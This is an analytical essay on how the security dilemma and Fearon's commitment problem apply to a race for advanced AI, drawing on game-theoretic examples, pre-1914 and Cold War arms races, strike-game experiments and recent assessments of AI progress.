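Jervis used the stag hunt to show how vulnerability discourages cooperation. A hunter who will starve unless he eats today is likely to chase the rabbit, even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. States can usually be more patient, because they are much harder to destroy than people. When a friend feared that Britain's defeat by American rebels at Saratoga in 1777 would ruin the country, Adam Smith replied that "there is a great deal of ruin in a nation". But a government that expected its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage might doubt that it could recover.

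### A promise that nobody can enforce

A rising country that has little use for domination could promise its rival a generous share of the new wealth. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why the rival might fight anyway. War destroys things, so there is always some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. Fearon gave two main reasons why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. They may have secrets that they can't credibly share, or they may face a commitment problem, which means that a state can't bind itself to keep a promise it may later gain by breaking.

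Suppose two countries, A and B, must divide a prize worth 1 today and another worth 1 tomorrow. If they go to war, each side loses 0.1 by fighting, and the winner takes everything from then on. B would have a 70 per cent chance of winning a war today but only a 30 per cent chance tomorrow, because A is growing stronger.

- If B fights today, it can expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.1, or 1.3.
- If B waits, it could expect only 0.3 − 0.1, or 0.2, from fighting tomorrow. A will therefore concede only 0.2 tomorrow. Even if A lets B have the entire prize today, B gets at most 1.2.

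B attacks, although an agreement could have left both countries better off. If A gave B all of today's prize and 0.35 of tomorrow's, B would have 1.35 and A would have 0.65, more than the 0.5 it can expect from a war today. A would sign that agreement, but tomorrow it could cut B's share to 0.2 and B would have to accept. B can foresee this, so the agreement doesn't stop it from attacking.

Neither government in the example misjudges the other or wants a war. In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because "it fears the peace it will have to accept", even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. He cites the 1991 war over Kuwait. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had great leverage because the United States relied on oil.

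This differs from the usual security dilemma, in which states arm because they can't be sure of each other's motives. Here, better knowledge of A's motives would not help. A is not entirely innocent, since it would use its new strength to get a better deal, but most governments would do the same.

Making everyone richer doesn't solve the problem by itself. If the prize and the cost of war both grow a thousandfold, B still attacks, because it expects 1,300 from war and at most 1,200 from waiting. The size and speed of the shift in power matter more. In the original example, if B's chance of winning fell only to 50 per cent, A would have to concede 0.4 tomorrow. B could then get as much as 1.4 by waiting, compared with 1.3 from war, so A could offer enough to keep the peace.

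*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) found that large, rapid shifts in power are common to three kinds of war: preventive wars, wars that begin because striking first brings an advantage, and wars over things that are themselves a source of power. Finland's war with the Soviet Union in 1939 may belong to the last kind. Stalin wanted some tiny islands that he seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. Fearon argues that the Finns refused largely because they could not trust Stalin to stop there, and a concession would have left them less able to resist his next demand. A country asked to give up advanced chips or computing power would face a similar choice.

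The best-known case is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared Russia's growing army. Even without attacking, a stronger Russia could support the Slavs in the Balkans more aggressively and perhaps break up Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. He doesn't claim that this fear alone caused the war, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, but the fear made them more willing to risk war.

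### Leaders, secrets and independence

Motives can change, although Fearon assumed they don't, and this gives a declining state another reason to worry. Jervis had pointed out that leaders cannot bind their successors. Patell and Guest add that power may itself change what a government wants. No official has ever held as much power as a decisive strategic advantage would bring, so good behaviour under ordinary conditions is weak evidence of how an official would behave with that much power.

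A small yearly risk can add up. If there is a 5 per cent chance each year that a government willing to exploit such an advantage takes office, the chance of at least one within 20 years is 64 per cent. A rival that wanted 20 years of restraint could be only 36 per cent confident of getting it. That is too low to make restraint worthwhile, even when domination is worth nothing and defeat is worth −100.

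Growth also makes it harder to back a promise with money. Suppose a country puts up $1 trillion that it will lose if it abuses its power. After a thousandfold expansion, that loss would be about as large a share of its wealth as $1 billion is today. Spending money now as a sign of good faith doesn't help either. Patell and Guest argue that an aggressive state has even more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive attack, because it plans to exploit its advantage later. So it would be at least as willing to spend the money.

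Secrecy makes all of this worse. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. Convincing the Russians of its strength might have led them to compromise, but Japan could not have explained how it planned to win without making victory less likely. The same problem arises with AI, because demonstrating what a system can do may help a rival copy it or defend against it. Rendall and colleagues add that a country could enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival's hackers had already compromised its systems.

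Openness doesn't always prevent war, though. Powell observes that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it became more certain of what Hitler wanted. Days before the war began, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really meant to annex land in the east, Halifax could see no way of accommodating him.

Powell also describes a cause of war that requires no shift in power. Deterring a rival costs money every year, and a government may decide that one war would be cheaper. A country that spent 20 units a year on deterrence would recover the cost of a 150-unit war in less than eight years if it were sure to win and could then disarm. Growth would not change this calculation if both costs rose in proportion.

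The greatest fear is the loss of independence. Jervis considered this the worst consequence of being the only one to hold back, but thought its severity would vary. Submission is less frightening if the two countries share a culture or an ideology, or if the losing side's citizens expect to become richer. The promise of AI wealth could therefore, in principle, make the citizens of a weaker country less afraid. Their government would be less reassured, because it would lose its own power first.

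Drexler argues from diminishing returns that a country that already has plenty gains little by seizing more. But by the same reasoning, extra wealth is poor compensation for anything else the country loses. For example, if no amount of wealth is worth more than 1 to a government and it values its independence at 2, no amount of wealth can make up for losing that independence. A country also can't be sure of having its wealth next year if it keeps it only because a stronger power allows it to.

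### Would a country go to war to stop a rival's AI?

In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney applies both of Fearon's reasons to superintelligence. Satellites can show how large a rival's data centres are, but not which algorithms are running inside or how capable the resulting AI is. This information gap will widen if developers keep their best models to themselves for longer, although well-placed spies could narrow it.

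Delaney considers the commitment problem more serious. Countries usually keep treaties partly because others can punish them for cheating, for example by refusing to trade. A country with a decisive strategic advantage would have little to fear from such punishment. Delaney thinks the only country to develop superintelligence would have a more than 50 per cent chance of gaining such an advantage. Other countries would then depend on its goodwill, which could give them a rational case for attacking before it gained that advantage.

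Delaney doesn't think a rival's success would be unacceptable in itself. If the leading country could guarantee that it would leave others alone and share the wealth, they would much prefer this to risking nuclear war. But they have no reason to believe such a promise. He would like to see research on ways to make it believable, including an AI that refuses to help its own country overpower others.

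Delaney's estimate of the odds of a decisive advantage is the weakest part of his argument. One reader who had looked into the question put the odds below 10 per cent, because almost none of the weapons people imagine would reliably prevent nuclear retaliation. Suppose a country that loses the race loses 100 if the winner gains a decisive advantage and nothing otherwise. Its expected loss is 50 at Delaney's odds of 50 per cent, and 10 at odds of 10 per cent. If dominating a rival is worth 90, a government that accepted Delaney's estimate would need to be 91 per cent confident that its rival would hold back before doing so itself, while one that put the odds at 10 per cent would need to be 67 per cent confident.

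A government might also doubt that the rival was close to superintelligence, or that it would abuse the advantage. Patell and Guest think such doubts make reassurance much more feasible. Suppose a government saw a one-in-two chance that a decisive advantage was possible, the same chance that the rival would then get it, and the same chance that the rival would then use it to destroy other states. The chance of all three would be one in eight. The rival could then make war look like the worse option without proving its goodwill beyond doubt.

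### Do rich countries have too much to lose?

Rich countries have more to lose in a war than poor ones, and more to offer in a bargain. Both should make them less likely to fight, but neither prevents war as reliably as one might expect.

In the example with the two prizes, doubling the cost of war from 0.1 to 0.2 changes little. B now expects 1.2 from fighting today but at most 1.1 from waiting, because A has to concede only 0.1 tomorrow. A costlier war weakens B's bargaining position as much as it discourages B from attacking. B does better to wait only when the cost exceeds 0.4, and by then A concedes nothing tomorrow, so B accepts a terrible deal to avoid a war that would be even worse for it.

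In Fearon's own model, the dispute never ends. If each year counts 95 per cent as much as the one before, and the odds shift as in the example, B should attack unless the war would do it more harm than 13 years of holding the prize would be worth. Whether growth raises the harm that far depends on what the two countries are fighting over. The value of a small island may barely change as they grow richer, while a war over it could wreck two economies a thousand times larger than today's. If the prize is the power to decide who gets all the new wealth, its value grows along with everything a war would destroy.

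Wealth helps more as something to bargain with, if it arrives in time. In the original example, B attacks because A can give it at most 1 today. If A could add 0.11 from another source, B would get 1.31 and stay at peace. Powell (2004) names limited resources as one of three ingredients of this kind of conflict, along with rapidly changing circumstances and the inability to commit to later payments. A country that became rich before it became dangerous could therefore pay its rival in advance. But if superintelligence brings the wealth and the power together, the rival must again rely on a promise of later payment.

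The rising country could also give up some of its new strength. European powers once followed a practice called compensation, in which a state that gained territory was expected to let others gain some too, so that they had less reason to attack it. Fearon sees this as a way around the commitment problem, because a state that has given strength away can't use it later.

Nuclear weapons may prevent the shift in power altogether, as Fearon argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population and a minuscule economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He argues that even massive economic growth from AI would give a country no meaningful advantage in taking territory from a nuclear-armed rival. If so, B's chance of resisting conquest would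 hardly fall, and B would have little reason to attack early.

That argument is the best reason to think that great wealth need not bring great fear, and it comes from the scholar whose theory best explains the fear. It applies better to survival than to lesser disputes. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction won by the side willing to run the greater risk of nuclear war. A government fighting for its existence would presumably accept a very high risk. One defending a distant ally might not, so a richer rival could still hope to win a dispute over Taiwan.

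Governments also have to believe that their nuclear weapons will keep working. In the same volume, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders expect AI to do, whether or not they are right. Rendall and colleagues think that, for now, most policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They also find it hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war over a nuclear-armed rival's seemingly harmless research. They are less sure what would happen if one country's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take that risk again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

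*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* compares three scenarios and finds that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a country would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. This fits Fearon's model well, because a country that expects to lose its monopoly is stronger now than it will be later. A country that wins the race may therefore start to fear losing its monopoly.

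## What do past arms races and experiments show?

The naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914 is a standard example of the security dilemma, but it only partly fits the theory. A German law of 1898 provided for 19 battleships, and a second law in 1900 doubled the number to 38. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who designed the programme, wanted a fleet large enough that Britain, even after defeating it, would be too weak to face France and Russia. He didn't expect to outbuild the Royal Navy, but he thought this threat would force Britain to give Germany a freer hand overseas.

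In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, a battleship so much faster and more heavily armed than earlier ones that it made them nearly obsolete. Britain had the most old battleships, so it had the most to lose. From then on Britain and Germany counted dreadnoughts, including the faster and more lightly armoured battlecruisers. In 1909 the Admiralty warned ministers that Germany might have 17 by the spring of 1912, and perhaps 21. The government had planned to order four new ships that year but ordered eight. In the spring of 1912, Germany had nine and Britain had 15.

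By August 1914 Britain had 29 dreadnoughts and Germany had 17. Both fleets had nearly doubled in little more than two years, but the ratio between them had barely changed, from 1.67 to 1.71.

Britain was close to being a security seeker, since it already had the empire it wanted. But its leaders thought they would be safe only with a clear lead, and by 1912 they were aiming for 60 per cent more dreadnoughts than Germany. Britain had a small army and imported much of its food, so a fleet merely equal to Germany's would not have reassured it. Germany wanted more than safety, as Tirpitz meant to use the German fleet as leverage.

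Even so, British ministers could not be sure what Germany was after. When the war minister, Lord Haldane, went to Berlin in 1912 to seek a deal, the German government offered to build warships more slowly if Britain promised to stay neutral, and the British refused. Germany might have wanted that promise because it feared France and Russia, or because it hoped to defeat them without British interference.

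The Anglo-German naval race had cooled before the First World War began. Germany moved money to its army after 1912, and in early 1913 Tirpitz indicated that he could accept about ten German battleships for every 16 British ones. The race therefore can't explain the war by itself. But it had helped push Britain towards France and Russia, so Germany had spent heavily on a fleet that made Britain a likely enemy. A build-up can defeat its own purpose in this way even if the country wants more than safety.

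### Was the Cold War a security dilemma?

In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, Jervis (2001) examined American and Soviet archives because behaviour alone could not show whether fear or greed drove the two sides. If the Cold War was a security dilemma, he reasoned, the documents should show that leaders saw their own policies as defensive, regretted the conflict and would have welcomed ways to ease it. The main obstacle to a settlement should have been each side's fear that the other would exploit it.

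The American documents came fairly close to this. The United States had most of what it wanted in 1945 and would gladly have kept the world as it was. Soviet leaders did not accept the status quo, because they believed history was moving towards communism and that they had a duty to help it along. When President Kennedy met the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in Vienna in 1961, he complained about Soviet efforts to eliminate free systems in countries associated with the United States. Khrushchev replied that nobody could chain or burn an idea, and that communism would triumph by the will of the peoples themselves.

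Stalin had been even harder to reassure. According to Jervis, he needed foreign enemies to justify his power at home, and no reasonable American gesture would have persuaded him to do without the atomic bomb. Jervis concluded that the root of the Cold War was at best a clash of social systems.

He also described a "deep" security dilemma, in which two states are both willing to give up expansion in return for safety, but no arrangement can make them both feel safe. For example, each may feel secure only if its army is larger than the other's. Better diplomacy might end a conflict that rests on mistrust alone, but it can't solve this problem. Britain's demand for a 60 per cent lead at sea was somewhat similar.

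The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows how hard it can be to classify a motive as offensive or defensive, because the answer depends on how far back one traces the reasons. The crisis at first looked like a security dilemma, in which the Soviet Union feared for Cuba and for its own safety, and the United States misjudged the pace of the Soviet missile programme. Later research suggested that Khrushchev wanted missiles in Cuba partly to put pressure on the Western position in West Berlin, which is an offensive motive. But he seems to have cared about Berlin because he wanted to prop up East Germany and keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands, which are defensive aims.

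The theory fits the arms competition best, at least after the mid-1960s, when the Soviet Union could retaliate against any American first strike. Jervis found that leaders on both sides were by then driven by "nightmares of inferiority" and did not expect to profit from superiority. In his clearest case, the Soviet Union kept an oversized army in Europe, arranged for an offensive, though its leaders seem never to have seriously planned an unprovoked attack on Western Europe after 1950. Western governments had to assume the worst, so the United States built more nuclear forces and more ways of using them, which in turn threatened the Soviet Union.

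This history weakens the hope, shared by Fearon and many other political scientists, that secure nuclear forces make relative strength unimportant. American and Soviet leaders never believed that they did. American officials reasoned that, because a nuclear war would be irrational, they had to keep proving they were willing to risk one. They also thought that losing any country to communism would encourage further challenges, so they competed over places that had little value in themselves.

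Fear also restrained both governments. During the missile crisis, Kennedy probably didn't need to promise secretly that he would withdraw American missiles from Turkey, and Khrushchev could probably have obtained more in return for backing down, but neither pushed for better terms. The Cold War ended only after Gorbachev gave up the idea that international politics was a class struggle, which suggests that ending it took a change in one side's aims as well as reassurance.

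### Do great powers ever escape?

Rosato (2026) reviews a longer record, great-power relations from 1871 to 1990, and reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. He finds that the security dilemma never went away and almost always led great powers to compete, "more or less intensely", for the means to security. In *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, Mearsheimer (2026) describes great-power competition over the past 226 years as endemic.

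Offence-defence theorists, including Jervis and, in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Glaser, expect competition to vary with conditions. History gives them some support. Britain raced against Germany's growing fleet but not against America's, which was also growing, and in 1922 it accepted naval equality with the United States. An ocean separated the two countries, and no American army was waiting to invade Britain. The Soviet Union and the United States agreed to limit missiles and missile defences in 1972, once each could retaliate against the other. If the security dilemma is always present, its presence can't explain why rivalry was fierce in some decades and mild in others.

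A pessimist could fairly reply that Britain accepted equality because it could not afford to outbuild the Americans, and that the superpowers kept improving their weapons after 1972. But "more or less intensely" could cover anything from an all-out arms race to the routine replacement of old ships. If it does, the two schools may disagree less about the historical record than they seem to. Even governments that accept they will always compete to some extent can have a lot to gain from competing less.

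### Do arms races lead to war?

Case studies can't show how often arms races end in war. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with three of the other 71.

However, most of those wars were parts of the two world wars, because Wallace counted each pair of enemies separately. Paul Diehl repeated the analysis in 1983 with different measures and fewer double-counted wars. He found that only a quarter of disputes that followed a build-up on both sides became wars, and that most wars began without such a build-up. Susan Sample studied disputes from 1816 to 1993 and again found that build-ups made escalation more likely, but the link disappeared after 1945. Nuclear weapons are one possible reason.

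All three started from disputes that had already broken out, so they would have missed any arms race that prevented one. Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison avoided this problem in 2005 by starting from pairs of countries that historians had identified as rivals. They found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely, which is evidence against the view that arms races usually deter attack.

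It is still hard to tell whether arms races cause wars, because rivals arm when they expect a war. In a hypothetical group of 100 pairs of rivals, 20 have quarrels so serious that half will fight whether or not they race, while only 5 per cent of the other 80 will fight. If 16 of the dangerous pairs and eight of the calmer ones have an arms race, 35 per cent of the racing pairs will go to war, compared with 7 per cent of the rest. The racing pairs fight nearly five times as often, although arms have no effect in this example. Comparing rivals only with other rivals reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since some rivalries are much more dangerous than others. The statistics are therefore good evidence that an arms race is a warning sign of war, but weaker evidence that stopping the race would prevent the war.

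Some countries don't arm even when a rival does. China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964, two years after it had defeated India in a border war. India acquired nuclear weapons in the late 1980s, in response to Pakistan, a much smaller country, rather than to China. A simple theory of relative strength would predict that India would hurry to build its own after China's test.

In *The Cost of Restraint*, Yogesh Joshi and Rohan Mukherjee (2026) use interviews and newly available archives to explain when a country follows a rival in getting nuclear weapons. They focus on the danger of not having a bomb, which depends on how threatening the rival's bomb is. Scholars had usually focused on the expense of a bomb and the trouble it causes with powerful allies and enemies. Joshi and Mukherjee conclude that a country is most likely to follow a rival that has extensive aims and weaker conventional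 forces. Indian leaders judged Pakistan a greater nuclear threat than China.

A rival that is already stronger on the ground presumably gains less from a nuclear weapon than a weaker one with large ambitions, which can use it as a shield and attempt things it could not have risked before. If so, Indian leaders did care about relative strength, but they looked at what the new weapon would let each rival do and whether the rival would want to do it. India is only one case, and it tested a nuclear device in 1974, which it described as peaceful, so the evidence isn't conclusive. But it does show that a government may tolerate even a stronger neighbour's new weapon if it thinks that neighbour's aims are limited.

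### Will people strike when they have nothing to gain?

Historians can argue about what Tirpitz or Khrushchev wanted, but an experimenter can design a game in which attacking brings no gain. *Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) describes such a game. Two strangers each received 1,500 yen and had 60 seconds to press a button. If neither pressed it, both kept their money. The first to press it paid 100 yen and took nothing from the other player, who lost 1,000 yen and could not retaliate.

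Nobody could make money by striking, yet almost half the players struck. They could have done so out of spite, since a striker finished well ahead of the victim. So the researchers also ran a version in which only one player could strike and had nothing to fear from the other. In that version, only one person out of 26 struck.

Two later studies changed the stakes. *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (Mifune, Hizen and colleagues, 2016) tested 399 students, some alone and some in groups of three. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) reports a game with 176 students. The payoffs resemble a trust dilemma, so the threshold formula gives how confident a player must be that the other won't strike for restraint to be the better choice. The figures below assume that if both players strike, each is equally likely to be first.

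| Study | Both hold back | Strike first | Other strikes first | Confidence needed | Share who struck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simunovic and colleagues | 1,500 yen | 1,400 yen | 500 yen | 82% | Almost half |
| Mifune and colleagues, one against one | 500 yen | 400 yen | 100 yen | 60% | About 40% |
| *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* | 1,000 yen | 900 yen | 500 yen | 67% | 19% |

The players' fear was justified in the first game, where only about half held back, far fewer than the 82 per cent needed to make restraint the better bet. In the last game, 81 per cent held back, so the players who struck could expect to lose money. But the share who struck doesn't rise steadily with the confidence needed for restraint. The formula can explain why a frightened player strikes, but it doesn't predict how many will be frightened.

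In an experiment by Mifune and colleagues, groups of three that faced a single person struck about twice as often as players in any other matchup. The researchers had expected people to strike more often when they faced a group. Perhaps the groups were more afraid because they had three times as much money to lose between them. Or they may have struck because they thought a lone opponent would be afraid of them and panic.

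The players in these games had no history of conflict. In the 2017 study, the experimenters grouped players by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, and players struck members of their own group exactly as often as members of the other. Nationality made more difference in a similar game described in *War or Peace?* (2017), in which 115 American, 106 Chinese and 99 Japanese students saw only the flag of each opponent's country. Chinese students struck Japanese opponents 20 percentage points more often than they struck other Chinese students, and struck American opponents 12 points more often. Japanese students struck Chinese opponents 25 points more often than they struck other Japanese students, while American students treated all three nationalities alike.

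The researchers then let anyone who had struck switch to a second button, which made both players safe at the same small cost to each. Most switched, so they had mainly wanted protection. But once the players belonged to real rival nations, fear was no longer the only motive. Of all the Chinese students, 15 per cent still chose to harm a Japanese opponent, and 24 per cent of the Japanese students still chose to harm a Chinese one.

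A second experiment in *War or Peace?* tested whether the news could change this. In it, 127 American adults each watched one of two television interviews about trade with China. Those who saw the more positive interview struck Chinese opponents less often, and those who saw the more negative one were angrier about China's rise. The statistical evidence that the interviews affected strikes against Chinese opponents in particular was borderline.

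### An arms race in the laboratory

None of those players could arm themselves. In *Arms Races and Conflict*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) let 228 Australian students do so over 12 rounds. In each round, a player earned between 1.70 and 3.40 Australian dollars from a lottery and could buy one "rocket" for a dollar. A player with more rockets than the opponent could pay $1.50 to strike. The victim lost all earlier lottery winnings and 90 per cent of later ones, and could never strike back. If both players had the same number of rockets, a strike ruined both.

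The students did not behave like purely selfish and rational players, who would never buy a rocket. A strike in the last round costs money and brings nothing, so such players would not make one. They would then need no rockets for that round, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

| Version of the game | Pairs in which someone struck | Average spent on rockets per player |
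|---|---|---|
| Each sees the other's rockets | 13 of 29 (45%) | $7.22 |
| Rockets are hidden | 3 of 29 (10%) | $7.60 |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 21 of 30 (70%) | $2.43 |
| One starts half a rocket ahead, and the two can trade | 7 of 26 (27%) | $3.27 |

In the first version, 12 pairs stayed level by buying a rocket in every round, so each player paid $12 for a peace they could have had for nothing. In the other 17 pairs one player got ahead, and 13 of those pairs ended in a strike, usually at once. Of the players who bought rockets in the first two versions, 82 per cent said they did so for protection, and fewer than 5 per cent said they wanted to strike. Not all the strikes were defensive, though, as three players waited to strike until the last round, when the opponent could no longer harm them.

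A small lead was more dangerous than a large one. In the third version, 15 of the 21 strikes came when the players were only half a rocket apart, while seven of the nine peaceful pairs kept a gap of at least one and a half rockets. A player who is well ahead can wait, but one who is barely ahead may lose the lead in the next round and so has a reason to strike now, much like the declining state in Fearon's theory. Four players who at first neither struck nor armed lost their lead, and their opponents then struck them.

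Hiding players' rockets from their opponents made peace more likely, although Fearon lists secrecy as a cause of war. In 16 pairs, one player was ahead at some point without knowing it, and none of these players attacked. Attacking an equally armed opponent would have ruined both players, so not knowing who was ahead discouraged attacks. Secrecy didn't save any money, because players kept buying rockets as insurance.

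Trade had a large effect. In the fourth version, players could also share $7 in each round if they agreed on how to divide it, and they nearly always split it equally. A strike ended the trade for good, so the extra money depended on the opponent's survival, unlike a simple increase in both players' incomes. The result shows that trade can help, but Europe's great powers traded heavily before 1914 and still went to war.

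Players' behaviour also depends on the rules of the game. In this game, even the smallest lead allowed a complete and safe victory, so it is closer to a race for a decisive strategic advantage than to the Anglo-German naval race. *The Costs of Conflict* describes another laboratory arming game, in which cooperation rose by nearly a third when larger arsenals made conflict more destructive.

### Does it help to see the other side's view?

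If people strike because they misread each other, imagining the other side's view might help. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) tested this idea in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, running matching survey experiments with members of the public in China and the United States. They asked some respondents to consider the situation as the other country saw it. The answers were consistent with the spiral model, especially among the Chinese respondents.

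Taking the other side's perspective changed which policies people supported, but it often made them favour escalation. This is a problem for Butterfield's hope that a better imagination would ease the dilemma. People who already think a rival is hostile may find new reasons to fear it when they imagine its point of view. Abbe (2026), who reviewed behavioural research on how Americans and Chinese perceive each other, also warns of the risks of relying on perspective-taking and empathy. But *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), which reanalyses survey and experimental data from the two countries, found that perspective-taking reduced support for escalation, while nationalism predicted more of it. It is too early to say whether perspective-taking eases the dilemma or worsens it.

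*The Damocles Delusion* reports experiments in the United States and China which suggest that people who feel their country is powerful rely more on gut feeling and see greater threats. A survey of Russian elites and the documents of American officials during the Cold War suggest the same. If this is right, a rising country could be more afraid than a declining one, the opposite of what we would expect from the theory of preventive war.

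### From students to governments

A student who attacks in a strike game risks a few dollars, decides alone and never meets the victim, whereas a government has intelligence services, advisers and months to think, and must live with its rival afterwards. A government can also negotiate, inspect or buy better defences, which the games did not allow. Survey respondents are even further from a government's position, because they choose between policies they will never have to carry out.

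Some of these differences may matter less than they appear to. Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and ordinary people and found that political scientists had exaggerated how differently the two groups make decisions. He and his colleagues also ran three large experiments and found that groups were just as prone as individuals to biases that favour hawkish choices. More time to decide might encourage restraint, since another of his studies links intuition to retaliation and careful thought to diplomacy. But players in the 2016 strike game had five minutes to decide, and about 40 per cent of those who faced a single opponent alone still struck.

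The results also vary between experiments. In the 2017 game with the painters, 30 per cent of men struck but only 5 per cent of women did, while in the three-country study sex made no difference. Because the results vary this much, a strike rate from a laboratory is not a reliable estimate of the chance of war. The experiments are more useful for showing that fear alone can lead people to strike, because the games offered nothing to win.

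The experiments can't show how fear affects people's decisions when an attack could also destroy the attacker. In most of the games, a successful attacker lost little and the victim couldn't retaliate. Students in the arms-race game almost never struck when they were equally armed and a strike would ruin both sides. Kennedy and Khrushchev, who had far more to lose, each probably conceded more than he had to.

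## Does AI make the dilemma sharper or milder?

Building a data centre reveals less about a country's plans than building tanks does. The same data centre can run models that design drugs, manage warehouses or search another country's software for flaws. Jervis thought the security dilemma would almost disappear if observers could tell defensive forces from offensive ones, and AI sharpens the dilemma by making them harder to tell apart. Its effects on the balance between attack and defence are more mixed.

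### What is the data centre for?

In the RAND and Perry World House collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare AI with nuclear technology. A nuclear power station is largely separate from a country's armed forces, so inspectors can visit one without learning much about the country's tanks or aircraft. AI is used throughout the economy and much of the military, and its civilian and military versions look alike. Inspectors who studied a model closely enough to learn its purpose could also learn trade secrets and military weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe call this a "dead zone" for arms control.

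They also expect AI to make weapons harder to recognise than they are today. A crewless warship needs no crew quarters, so a cargo ship fitted with AI navigation and missile launchers could pass for an ordinary merchant ship.

Governments can sometimes make military and civilian technology easier to tell apart. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s, they had put the missiles in remote underground silos to survive an attack, while the space rockets stayed above ground and carried heavier loads. Neither country did this to reassure the other, but it made the missiles easy to distinguish from the rockets. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments could deliberately separate military AI from civilian AI, for example by running it on different hardware. That would help two states that seek only security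 convince each other of their intentions. But a greedy state could separate some of its military AI and hide the rest among its civilian systems.

The problem is already bad with penetration-testing tools, which security teams use to attack their own networks and find the weak points. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports rise in AI-driven attacks*, hackers have used AI versions of these tools to attack other people's networks since September 2026, and anyone can download some of them free. A government that learned a rival had the tools could not tell from that alone how the rival meant to use them.

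Some spending on AI is still as harmless as Jervis's window bars. In the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that a country can harden its data centres, keep spare capacity and learn to trace attacks without gaining much power to hurt anyone. However, a rival that fears what the data centres produce won't want them better protected.

### How much AI does a rival have?

Governments can count missile silos from satellite images, but there is no agreed unit for measuring AI capabilities. Rendall and colleagues say current assessments of these capabilities are imprecise and often wrong, and they expect governments to reach different conclusions about the balance of power.

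*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews that OpenAI staff held with senior figures in national security, none of whom was confident of predicting how AI would affect the field. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, said that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers. AI's effects are hard to predict partly because a model's ability, unlike a missile's range, isn't fixed. A model that fails a task may succeed when it has more computing power to reason with.

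Pruet and colleagues propose two measures that governments could track: the rate at which a country can run AI models of a given quality, and the time it would take to redirect that computing power in an emergency. A country with twice its rival's computing power could still be weaker in a crisis if it needed six months to redirect that power and the rival needed a week. Neither measure would show what the models were doing.

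Even the companies that build AI models struggle to measure them. Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, used a staff survey in a February 2026 risk report. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. In informal polls that October, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered the polls very weak evidence and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. A foreign spy who obtained only the polls could have badly overestimated Anthropic's progress.

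A foreign analyst who looked only at released products could have made the opposite mistake. The blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that Anthropic's public models alone could support the view that, apart from one jump, the pace of progress had not changed. The acceleration became clear only when METR included Anthropic's unreleased models.

### Does faster progress widen a lead?

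The estimate of twofold acceleration comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they measured progress with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

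METR was confident that the company had not achieved this by increasing its training compute faster than before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI's help with research, though this figure is very uncertain. People still directed the work. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate gains on messier ones. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but was not confident of this.

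Faster progress doesn't necessarily give the leader a bigger lead. Suppose two countries each advance by one unit a month and the first is six units ahead, so the second is six months behind. If both double their speed, the gap stays at six units, but the second country is now only three months behind. If only the first doubles its speed, after a year it will be 18 units ahead, and the second will need another 18 months to reach the point the first has already reached.

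METR studied one company, so its assessment can't show which of these is happening. Anthropic's researchers had help from models that nobody outside the company could use, which suggests that the leader's advantage could grow. But rivals may have strong internal models too, and they can steal technology. Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, wrote in 2025 that the leading companies were far from ready to stop skilled government hackers from taking their technology.

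Small leads may also matter more at some points than at others. Pruet and colleagues give the example of military planning, where a move can look attractive for several steps and then turn out to be a trap. If the trap only becomes apparent at the tenth step, an AI that can reliably plan ten steps ahead will detect it, but one that can plan only nine will not. The side with the better AI can then set traps that the other side can't avoid, even though the two systems are almost equally good.

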